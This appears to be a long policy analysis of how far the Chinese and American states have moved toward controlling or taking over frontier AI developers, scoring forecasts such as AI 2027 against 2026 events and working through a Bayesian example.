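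Mythos cannot explain the earlier measures, however, because Anthropic first showed the model in 2026, at least nine months after officials advised researchers not to visit the United States and DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports. American chip controls date from 2022, so they could have influenced every measure in the table. But that explanation is hard to test, because almost anything Beijing has done since could count as a response.

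A third possibility is that Beijing wants to build national champions, in which case it should give favoured companies money and protection and avoid rules that hurt their business. State money is plentiful. In 2025 state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). In July 2026 Xi urged financial firms to invest early and for the long term in "hard technology". The export rules also leave room for business. An account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could go on commercialising their models "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

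But the 90 per cent figure covers far more than AI, and state investors own only about 5 per cent of DeepSeek. A government that cared only about its AI champions would not discourage them from buying Nvidia chips or make it harder for them to recruit researchers who want to travel. The chip guidance does help one champion, Huawei.

David Lin, a former CIA analyst, doubts that the state is backing a coherent set of winners. In *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), he writes that more than 30 provincial governments are financing rival AI companies. Anhui province justifies its AI investments by citing competition with other regions rather than Beijing's priorities.

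Lastly, the party may fear that private AI companies will become rival centres of power. If so, it would probably target the largest and most independent founders, weaken their control and punish defiance, as it did with Jack Ma after he publicly criticised regulators. Lin concludes that competition can produce winners in China, but Beijing decides what happens to them. New limits on who may fund AI start-ups, an idea from the July talks, would also fit this explanation.

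The treatment of DeepSeek does not suggest that the party is tightening control because it fears independent founders. State investors reportedly let DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, keep nearly all the votes. Manus, which got the harshest treatment, was too small to rival anyone. Still, AI founders may have given the party no reason to discipline them because they remember what happened to Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

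Leak prevention explains more of these measures than any other motive, and the wish for national champions explains most of the exceptions, such as the easy terms for open releases and online services. Alarm over Mythos may have made Beijing move faster in 2026. The agencies may also have different motives, which may explain some of the inconsistency in Chinese policy. The CAC worries about content and data, while the NDRC has promoted reviews that check whether other agencies' rules would harm the economy or business confidence, according to the Carnegie history.

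### Why steer a company instead of seizing it?

A June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review argues that Beijing would rather steer AI companies than seize them, because it already has strong levers over them and seizure would drive away the people it needs. Leading developers also need commercial customers and contact with open research. The state can compel a company to cooperate, but a nationalised developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

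The essay supports this with official documents that stress attracting talent, reforming pay, letting people move between companies and research institutes, and supporting private firms. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed the party's old promise to support both state and private business. These documents show that officials understand the harm of driving talent away, but not how much of that harm they would accept in a crisis.

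The essay predicts that Beijing will build a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry. State enterprises would expand the country's computing capacity, and government bodies would buy computing services, set standards, require evaluations and draw companies into national projects. China's current five-year plan already mentions leasing computing power, evaluating models, and national "monitoring and dispatch". Companies would stay formally independent but rely on the state for much of what they need. The main danger, according to the essay, is gradual "over-steering", in which controls grow heavy enough to stifle companies.

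Events since June are consistent with this account. MOFCOM has added registration and proposed new licences, state telecommunications companies have bought non-voting stakes in DeepSeek, and the state has seized nobody. But the lack of a seizure is weak evidence, since almost no one expected one within a few months.

The risk of losing talent is a weaker deterrent to a state takeover than it was in 2024. Beijing imposed travel restrictions even though they risk driving people away, and engineers under those restrictions could not leave the country in response to a takeover. They could still resign or do mediocre work, so some deterrent remains.

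### Is steering a takeover in all but name?

Critics can accept all of these facts and still conclude that the state has taken over the developers, because whoever has the final say over a company rarely needs to use it. Beijing can stop a founder from travelling, selling the company or buying chips, and it could probably stop an open release. A sensible founder would therefore work out what officials want and do it before being ordered to, which would look to outsiders like a private company making its own decisions.

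The Cairo Review essay concedes that Beijing can make a developer work like a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door". It also allows that American analysts may be right to see the developers as nationalised in all but name, though it calls their view incomplete. Lin stresses market forces but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks every Chinese founder building for foreign markets now understands that early freedom will eventually give way to government direction.

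The companies' behaviour is the best evidence against the critics. In 2025 Beijing launched a campaign urging companies in several industries, including AI, to compete on quality rather than price, but DeepSeek announced in 2026 that it would permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 per cent. DeepSeek had earlier returned to Nvidia chips when training on Huawei's failed, and large technology firms kept buying Nvidia's B300. Moonshot asked for an exemption before it agreed to give up its Cayman parent. None of these companies is known to have suffered for these decisions. They bargain with officials and sometimes get their way, which would be surprising if they had already lost control of their decisions.

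The critics' definition of a takeover is also too broad. If the power to crush a company counts as a takeover, China took over all its large private companies long before 2025, and the term describes nothing new in AI. Even by that definition, the party-state as a whole, rather than its security agencies, would have taken over the developers. But the critics are right that Beijing could move from steering the developers to commanding them quickly and without a public decision, since it would need no new law or shareholders.

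### What evidence would settle it?

The most telling evidence would be a founder losing a dispute over research. Suppose Liang wanted to use DeepSeek's chips to train a general model, but an official told the company to build a hacking tool instead. If DeepSeek complied over Liang's objection, the state would be directing its work. If the official came from the MSS or the army and could replace Liang for refusing, that would be a security takeover. If Liang openly refused and kept his job, chips and export licences, that would be strong evidence that the state was only steering.

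Evidence that officials had moved chips from one developer to another, or that an intelligence agency routinely received models before release and could hold them back, would be more informative than more permits. Permits would not settle the question, because a company can need approval for many things and still choose its own research.

Lin suggests measuring how closely a company is tied to the state by the share of its revenue from government contracts, whether key staff belong to the party or have held state or military posts, and whether it builds tools for the state that no agency can make itself. Outsiders could find some of this in a listing prospectus or in researchers' published biographies. These indicators measure how much a company depends on the state, not whether the state commands it, but a developer that earned most of its money from the security agencies would find it hard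 to refuse them.

Control would be hardest to identify if a founder quietly changed plans after meeting an official, since the official might have given an order or just made a good argument. Only internal messages or someone who attended the meeting could show which. The travel restrictions make it less likely that anyone who attended will speak freely from abroad.

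## What did forecasters expect in China, and did it happen?

Beijing has tightened its control over AI developers, as several forecasters expected, but it has not merged them into a national project. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and sends most of its new chips to a single guarded site. There is no public sign of either. Some of the scenario's steps are not due until 2027.

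### A national project around one company

*AI 2027* is a story that gives dates for events leading to AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. They published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They said their goal was to predict accurately.

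AI 2027 calls its leading Chinese company DeepCent, a fictional name. It lists DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as companies with strong projects, so any of them could have filled the role. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind the best American company, the fictional OpenBrain, and China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China's leader, who had been suspicious of software companies, then decides to pool the country's resources.

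| Date | What happens in China in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Nationalisation begins with a mechanism for companies to share information. Almost 50% of China's AI computing power works for a group led by DeepCent. Over 80% of new chips go to a zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. |
| End of 2026 | The companies share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres. The zone gets over 90% of new chips. |
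| February 2027 | The zone holds 40% of China's AI computing power. Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. |
| About mid-2027 | The best researchers have all merged into the group. |
| August 2027 | The zone holds 60% of China's AI computing power and gets nearly all new chips. |

According to the scenario's footnotes, the group does not get everything at once because many existing chips are used for ordinary work, such as choosing what people see on social networks, and others are in small, scattered clusters. In mid-2026 the zone has enough electricity for the world's largest single cluster, but it needs at least another year to get the chips. Researchers will "eventually" move into secure housing and offices there.

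Even if all of this came true, it would not necessarily be a security takeover, because the story does not put the Ministry of State Security or the army in charge of DeepCent. The Communist Party's leadership starts the project, and the intelligence agencies' main task is to steal American models.

The American government moves more slowly in the story. In February 2027 the president considers nationalising OpenBrain but only adds security requirements to its military contract. After the Chinese theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. By August officials have a contingency plan to take rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. In October the government gets seats on a joint committee that oversees the company but drops the idea of replacing the chief executive after employees protest.

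### A government project in America, and a Chinese rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder prediction about the United States and a vaguer one about China. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as a person.

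Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon under contract, as Boeing does, or join it in a shared venture, so the government would not have to own them. Either arrangement would be a security takeover if the Pentagon had the final say.

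He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. He also feared that companies racing each other would neglect safety.

In the chapter, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would probably have launched "a formidable AGI effort" by the time Washington acts. He gave no separate deadline for this and did not specify whether the party would take over private companies. In the essay's introduction, he expected an all-out race with the party at best and a war at worst.

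### Forecasts of continued private competition

The June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review predicted that the party-state would steer AI developers rather than seize them, and listed limits on foreign access to models among the first measures to expect in a crisis. In October, the commerce ministry proposed export licences for advanced models. But this forecast was easier to make than the one in *AI 2027*, because it came after the Manus order and the first report of travel approvals.

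*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) made no dated prediction, but the policy cycle it describes implies that Beijing tightens control when it feels strong. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Beijing takes control because China is falling behind.

The events of 2026 did not fully match either account. Chinese developers were short of chips and behind the best American models, as in the scenario. But officials focused on stopping people and know-how from leaving, which makes more sense if they thought China had expertise worth keeping.

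### How have others graded the forecasts?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has graded its predictions for 2025 but not those about Chinese nationalisation. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures, such as test scores and company valuations, had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group's blog listed no later grading as of 24 November 2026. Its next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends what governments should do, so it does not replace the earlier forecast.

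Outside graders have said little about China. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster whose team had contributed to the scenario's timelines, said in April that China was "noticeably absent" from the year's events, or that its activities were unknown. FutureSearch took this as evidence against a major Chinese role, but most of the new Chinese controls became public after April. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, but its published summary does not score China separately.

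Readers of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* disagree about whether China is racing the United States in AI. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), an evaluation written largely by Anthropic's Claude model, concluded that competition between the two countries had intensified as predicted. In the comments, one reader saw little or no evidence of a Chinese push to train ever larger models and argued that Beijing was hindering its companies by discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In 2026, another reader's two-year scorecard of the essay rated three predictions as on track and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. Neither evaluation marked the prediction of an American government project as failed, because its deadline had not passed.

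### The score

In this table, "unknowable" means that public evidence could not settle the claim either way.

| Claim | Date | Sign that would confirm it | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state tightens control over AI developers (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | New permits, bans or orders | Travel approvals, a blocked sale and export registration | Met |
| Nationalisation begins (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | A state body starts to merge developers or take the final say over them | No known case; state investors own about 5% of DeepSeek, nearly all without votes | Not met |
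| Companies share unpublished research through a state mechanism (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026, growing by year-end | Companies get rivals' methods or weights on official orders | No known case, but secrecy would be easy | Unknowable |
| One group uses almost 50% of China's AI computing power (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | Rivals' chips work on the group's projects | Companies still buy and use their own chips | Not met |
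| Over 80% of new chips go to one zone (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | A huge guarded data centre, and shortages elsewhere | No known zone; officials reportedly approved over 400,000 H200s for three companies | Not met |
| The best researchers merge into one group (*AI 2027*) | About mid-2027 | Leading researchers leave rival companies to join it | The companies remain separate | Not met, but not yet due |
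| Researchers move to a secure site (*AI 2027*) | "Eventually" | Leading researchers live and work in a guarded zone | Some reportedly need approval to travel abroad | Not met, but no deadline |
| The party launches a formidable AGI effort (Situational Awareness) | By about 2027 | A large central programme that aims at AGI | State money and plans, but experts dispute the aim | Partly met |
| Beijing steers private companies and does not seize them (The Cairo Review) | From June 2026 | More permits and no seizure | New export rules and no known seizure | Met so far |

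### Direction: tighter control

The scenario's prediction of tighter control deserves only modest credit, because the tightening had already begun. The first reported travel measures date from February and March 2025, and the scenario came out in April.

Aschenbrenner made a riskier prediction in June 2024, before DeepSeek was famous and when Beijing still appeared fairly relaxed about AI development. His prediction is hard to score because analysts disagree on whether China is trying to build AGI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* had argued in October 2025 that AGI was a top priority in the party's increasingly centralised technology planning.

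Both could be partly right, since a government can fund AGI research while putting most of its effort into applications. Naming a priority in a plan is also much weaker evidence of a "formidable" effort than committing a large share of the country's chips to it would be.

### Form: permits instead of a merger

One can reasonably defend the forecast of nationalisation. In the scenario, the process begins with companies sharing ideas, which outsiders might not notice. The commerce ministry also met developers in June and July 2026, just when the process starts in the scenario.

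However, those meetings were reportedly about foreign access to Chinese models. That summer, the heads of Chinese AI labs said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In October, MiniMax registered to release models openly. A government gathering its best research into a guarded national project would be unlikely to let participants publish model weights that Americans could download.

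The scenario wrongly predicted that the state would already be pooling chips, though import approvals and the planned network of data centres arguably give it the means to do so.

The forecast is easier to defend on the researchers. Requiring approval for travel suggests that officials see some of them as assets to protect, and the scenario set no date for their move to a secure site. However, researchers who need permission to travel still live at home and can leave to work for a competitor. The requirement fits the forecast, but it fits a policy of preventing leaks just as well.

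### Could China be doing it in secret?

Some of the predicted steps would be much easier to hide than others. A few engineers from rival companies could exchange methods every month without anyone outside finding out.

A central data centre would be far more visible. By February 2027 the zone in the scenario has computing power equal to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and draws 2 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Satellite images would probably show the buildings and power lines, even if nobody could tell who was using the chips. Five of the nine leading developers are listed on stock exchanges, so they would normally have to tell their shareholders if they gave half their computing power to a rival. The lack of public evidence is therefore strong evidence against a single giant site, weaker evidence against a group spread over many sites, and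 hardly any evidence against secret sharing of research.

### How much should the misses count?

The table lists three claims from *AI 2027* that were due in mid-2026 and did not come true. The claims are linked, because the predictions about a national project's chips could come true only if China started the project.

A long scenario is also unlikely to come true in full even if each step is plausible. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole scenario has only about a 17 per cent chance. The forecast was presented as a best guess but also as one of many possible futures. It included no probability for Chinese nationalisation, so it is impossible to tell how surprising it should be that nationalisation has not happened.

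They described their forecast up to the end of 2026, which includes the predicted start of nationalisation, as "substantially more grounded" than the rest. But they based this confidence on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, which are little help in predicting what Xi Jinping will decide.

### Timing: wrong or just late?

The best overall defence of AI 2027 is that AI has advanced more slowly than in the scenario, so Beijing has not yet had the shock that would make it act. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project stretched the scenario's later dates to match the slower pace. If we do the same for China, at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, nationalisation would come about 23 months after publication instead of 15, in around March 2027. The merger of researchers would move from mid-2027 to around September 2028.

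Kokotajlo's record shows that a political forecast can be right about an event but badly wrong about its date. In 2021 he predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. The restrictions came in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than he predicted, as Alexander acknowledged in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

The claim that China is merely late is open to question because the 65 per cent figure describes only 2025, and progress has since looked faster. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland brought forward their forecasts for automated coding by about a year and a half, according to FutureSearch. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought them forward slightly again in August.

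The more serious problem is that one likely shock came early. The *AI 2027 Tracker* judged that Anthropic's Mythos had matched the hacking ability of a model in the AI 2027 scenario about a year earlier than the scenario predicted. Chinese officials were reportedly very worried about Mythos, but their known response was to discuss export limits, not to pool the companies' chips. A greater shock could still lead to a national project. But if the developers are still competing for staff and chips at the end of 2028, slow progress in AI will no longer be a good explanation for why the forecast hasn't come true.

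## What can China's case show about the United States?

Most forecasts of a security takeover concern the United States, where companies build the most capable models. China's record is relevant to such a forecast only if the reason for expecting a takeover applies in both countries. When it does, the record is weak evidence against a takeover in the United States, but the US government's own behaviour is much better evidence of whether one will happen.

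In 2026 the American government punished one developer for refusing the military's terms, restricted two of that developer's models so tightly that they went offline, and put its own intelligence chief in charge of an AI task force. Security agencies were more visibly involved in these events than in any known Chinese measure. But no American security agency is known to have gained the final say over a developer.

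### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The best public account of the dispute that followed between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails between them.

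In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree and told its executives that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

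Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

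Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the rulings conflict. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, finding that Hegseth was entitled to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

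If a Chinese founder openly refused a security agency and kept his job, that would be strong evidence that the state was only steering. Amodei did this in the United States. He lost government contracts but still runs Anthropic, and Hegseth did not carry out the threat to compel the company.

The dispute did not end Anthropic's military role either. Asia Times reported that American forces kept using Claude to help target bombing sites in Iran. In June, The Cairo Review reported that Anthropic had engineers inside the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, to help with cyber operations against China.

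The government has since tried to avoid depending on one supplier. The Pentagon had agreed with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security memorandum signed in June. The memorandum directs agencies to make sure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that troops depend on. A company would therefore need permission to change its own product on the military's systems, although the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing so.

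### Voluntary access, then an order

The US government already knew informally what the companies were building. *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, a March 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, described an "off the books" system in which the major AI companies kept security officials informed of their progress, partly to avoid stricter rules.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that made this more formal. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary process:

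1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

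The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House planned to sign a version in May but dropped it after a few last-minute calls. American developers, like Chinese ones, can apparently win concessions before a rule takes effect.

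Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much harder line and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the version of Mythos for the general public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

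Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It argued that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its evidence.

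The order had a new legal basis. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It now treated such access as an export, citing its power over emerging technologies and the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Cairo Review essay infers that the NSA or other intelligence agencies were probably involved, but the department that acted was civilian.

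On 26 June the department exempted some trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls. A week later, Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations.

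OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that both companies' newest models received government approval before their wide release, which would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. A developer that has seen Anthropic's models go offline within hours has good reason to take part in the voluntary process. Similarly, in China, a requirement to file chatbots with the internet regulator became a licensing requirement in practice.

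### Government shares and the October task force

In June the Trump administration was reportedly discussing with OpenAI and other developers whether the government should buy shares in them before they listed on the stock market. In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2026) notes that politicians as far apart as Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders support the general idea as a way to give ordinary citizens a share of the wealth from AI. The government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

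The reports described only talks, and a stake would not necessarily increase the government's control. Zhang warns that a government that owns shares in a developer may hesitate to act against it, for example over safety, because it would lose money. She thinks China's National AI Fund has a different aim, coordinating DeepSeek's work with the rest of the Chinese supply chain, particularly its chipmakers. That motive is plausible, but the fund's stake is too small for it to outvote DeepSeek's founder.

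Trump announced the task force, which he calls the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October, days after saying that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. It will coordinate federal policy and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force*, 2026). Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. Clayton, the national intelligence director, will lead it jointly with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities.

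Putting an intelligence director in charge of AI policy may not be a step towards a security takeover. Neither account describes a power to give orders to companies, and Clayton is not a career intelligence officer. He had been intelligence director for two months, after serving as a federal prosecutor and as chairman of the securities regulator, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Trump may have chosen him for his experience with companies.

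### The two countries on the ladder

| Area | China | United States | Highest step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Some researchers reportedly need approval to travel abroad | Anthropic's foreign staff temporarily lost access to its best models | Permission in both, but longer-lasting in China |
| Capital | The state blocked the sale of Manus, and state investors hold minority stakes in several developers | Officials reportedly discussed buying shares | Permission in China; only talks in the United States |
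| Release | Public chatbots need an accepted filing, and some models need export registration | Early access is voluntary, but one order took two models offline | Permission in both |
| Military use | The army uses open models, and no known order compels developers to help | Developers have military contracts, and one paid a price for refusing the Pentagon's terms | No known step in China; attempted direction in the United States |

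China has a wider set of controls than the United States, and most of them are permanent. The American government has relied on contracts, threats and a temporary order, but it has gone further in using AI for military purposes. The Cairo Review essay found no evidence that Chinese developers were deeply involved in military work, whereas American developers supply the Pentagon and the NSA directly. The contrast may be less sharp than it seemed, because a congressional report in November, after the essay appeared, described visits by a Chinese military cyber unit to Zhipu.

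The two countries also act through different agencies. In the United States, the Pentagon fought Anthropic over its terms, the NSA's director decides which models the June order covers, and the intelligence director helps lead the task force. The known Chinese measures come mainly from economic ministries and the internet regulator.

Part of this difference must come from how much each country discloses. Anthropic's lawsuit put the Pentagon's emails in the public court record, while a similar dispute between DeepSeek and the Ministry of State Security might never become known. So although the American record shows that security agencies can be heavily involved with a developer without taking it over, it is not evidence that China's agencies are less involved.

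### When does one country test a forecast about another?

China's case can help test a forecast about the United States only if the forecast rests on a cause that isn't specific to the United States. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks to supercomputers. If that explains what happens to frontier AI, it should also apply in China. But a prediction that Trump will punish a company for criticising him rests on a local cause, so China's case cannot be used to test it.

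Some forecasts combine concerns that apply equally to both countries with concerns that matter more to one. Aschenbrenner worries about a chief executive having sole command of such a dangerous technology, which should concern Chinese leaders as much as American ones. He also argues that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies. China's experience provides little evidence on that point, because the country with the best models has the most to lose from theft.

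China's best models also trail the American ones. If governments take over developers only when a model passes some threshold of capability, and no Chinese model has passed it, the lack of a takeover in China is not evidence against the forecast. Nobody knows where such a threshold would be. The director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI to nuclear weapons on the same day the Commerce Department freed Anthropic's models, so even officials who accept the forecasters' premise may not draw the same conclusion.

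Finally, the evidence has to distinguish the forecast of a takeover from rival theories. A government will also tighten control over AI companies if it fears leaks, wants to help its own industry or dislikes powerful businessmen. So more permits in China fit the forecast, but they also fit most of the rival theories.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much the Chinese record should change someone's mind. All the numbers here are illustrative.

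Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that growing AI capability drives any major state to a security takeover. They then learn that China's party-state has generally tightened its control over AI developers, which they think was 90 per cent likely if the hypothesis is true and 70 per cent likely if it is false. They also learn that no Chinese security agency openly commands a leading developer. They put the chance of that at 60 per cent if the hypothesis is true, since a takeover could be secret or still to come, and at 95 per cent if it is false.

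It is easiest to follow the effect by imagining 1,000 possible worlds and removing those that do not match what happened.

| Worlds that remain | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Those in which China tightens control | 270 | 490 | 36% |
| Those in which it also has no open security command | 162 | 466 | 26% |

The tightening raises the probability of the hypothesis by only six points, because tightening was likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. The absence of open command then lowers the probability by ten points, leaving the hypothesis slightly less likely than at the start.

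The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning that China tightened control does not change the chance of open security command. This may be wrong. If permits give Beijing what it wants, tightening makes open command less necessary. If this raises the 60 per cent to 75, the final answer is 30 per cent, the same as before we considered the Chinese evidence. If tightening is instead the first stage of a takeover, the 60 per cent might fall to 50, and the answer would be 22 per cent.

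The result also differs from the probability of a takeover in the United States, which could happen for reasons specific to that country even if the general hypothesis is false. If an American takeover is 80 per cent likely when the hypothesis is true and 10 per cent likely when it is false, the Chinese evidence lowers its probability from 31 to 28 per cent. Different starting numbers would give a different answer, but only extreme ones would produce a large change.

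### Has Beijing always controlled its technology companies?

One objection is that the tightening has little to do with AI. The party-state had forced Ant Group, Alibaba and Didi to obey by 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so it might have tightened control over any successful new industry.

This is a good reason to give the tightening less weight. If the tightening was 85 per cent likely even without the hypothesis, it raises the hypothesis's probability only from 30 to 31 per cent. Some of the new measures seem specific to valuable technology, since the earlier crackdown did not target engineers' holidays or software exports. But fear of leaks explains those measures without any security takeover.

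The objection does not weaken the second observation. China has a long habit of controlling companies and the means to do it, yet it has apparently still not put a security agency in charge of one of its leading AI developers. If anything, that is more surprising than it would be in a country that normally leaves companies alone.

### Are the two governments reacting to each other?

The Chinese and American cases are not independent. Beijing held its talks on foreign access to Chinese models around the time of Washington's order to Anthropic, amid worries about Mythos. Washington justified that order partly by the risk that Chinese military intelligence would get the models. The Cairo Review essay says Chinese analysts see Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, and the presence of its engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override the state's demands.

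Tightening in both countries therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations. In the worked example, treating American tightening as a second observation of equal weight would raise the probability from 36 to 41 per cent, before considering whether a security agency has taken command. If Washington tightened only because Beijing had, the second observation should add nothing. The right increase is probably somewhere between these two. China's first travel advice came more than a year before the American order, but the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about weapons and surveillance, not about anything China had just done.

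The Chinese evidence still has some use despite the rivalry, because many forecasters expect fear of a rival to cause the takeover. When China faced a frightening American AI model, it responded with talks and export rules led by its commerce ministry. That is some evidence against the forecast, though a bigger shock could produce a different response.

### Do American courts make a takeover harder?

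American law limits the government's power to seize a company. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. According to the Cairo Review essay, a direct takeover of an AI developer would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and constitutional rights. So even if China did put a security agency in charge of DeepSeek, the United States might not do the same with its own developers.

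But the legal protection is stronger against seizure than against other kinds of control. The June order took effect within hours, and Anthropic complied while disputing its basis. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted it after 18 days. A security takeover does not require government ownership, so a president could come close to one through export licences, contracts and security rules.

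Courts may also defer to the government in an emergency such as an armed conflict, when a takeover is most likely. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges interfere in the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

Even so, an American developer can sue to resist the government, an option a Chinese founder lacks. In the worked example, suppose legal obstacles lower the chance of an American takeover, if the hypothesis is true, from 80 to 60 per cent. The overall probability then falls from 28 to 23 per cent, a larger change than all the Chinese evidence produced. American court rulings may therefore matter more to the forecast than anything known about the Chinese government.

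### Should China have been the easier case?

The same legal difference can also be used to argue the opposite. If courts and property rights are the obstacle to a government takeover, one should happen first in China, where they are weaker. Political scientists call this a most-likely case. A theory that fails where conditions favour it most is less likely to hold elsewhere. On this view, the absence of a takeover in China should lower the forecast for the United States by much more than a few points.

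The argument is unconvincing because law is not the only relevant difference. Beijing's other ways of influencing companies also reduce its need to take them over, and Washington has fewer of them. The Cairo Review essay suggests that Washington may leave companies too much freedom until a crisis and then intervene in a rush.

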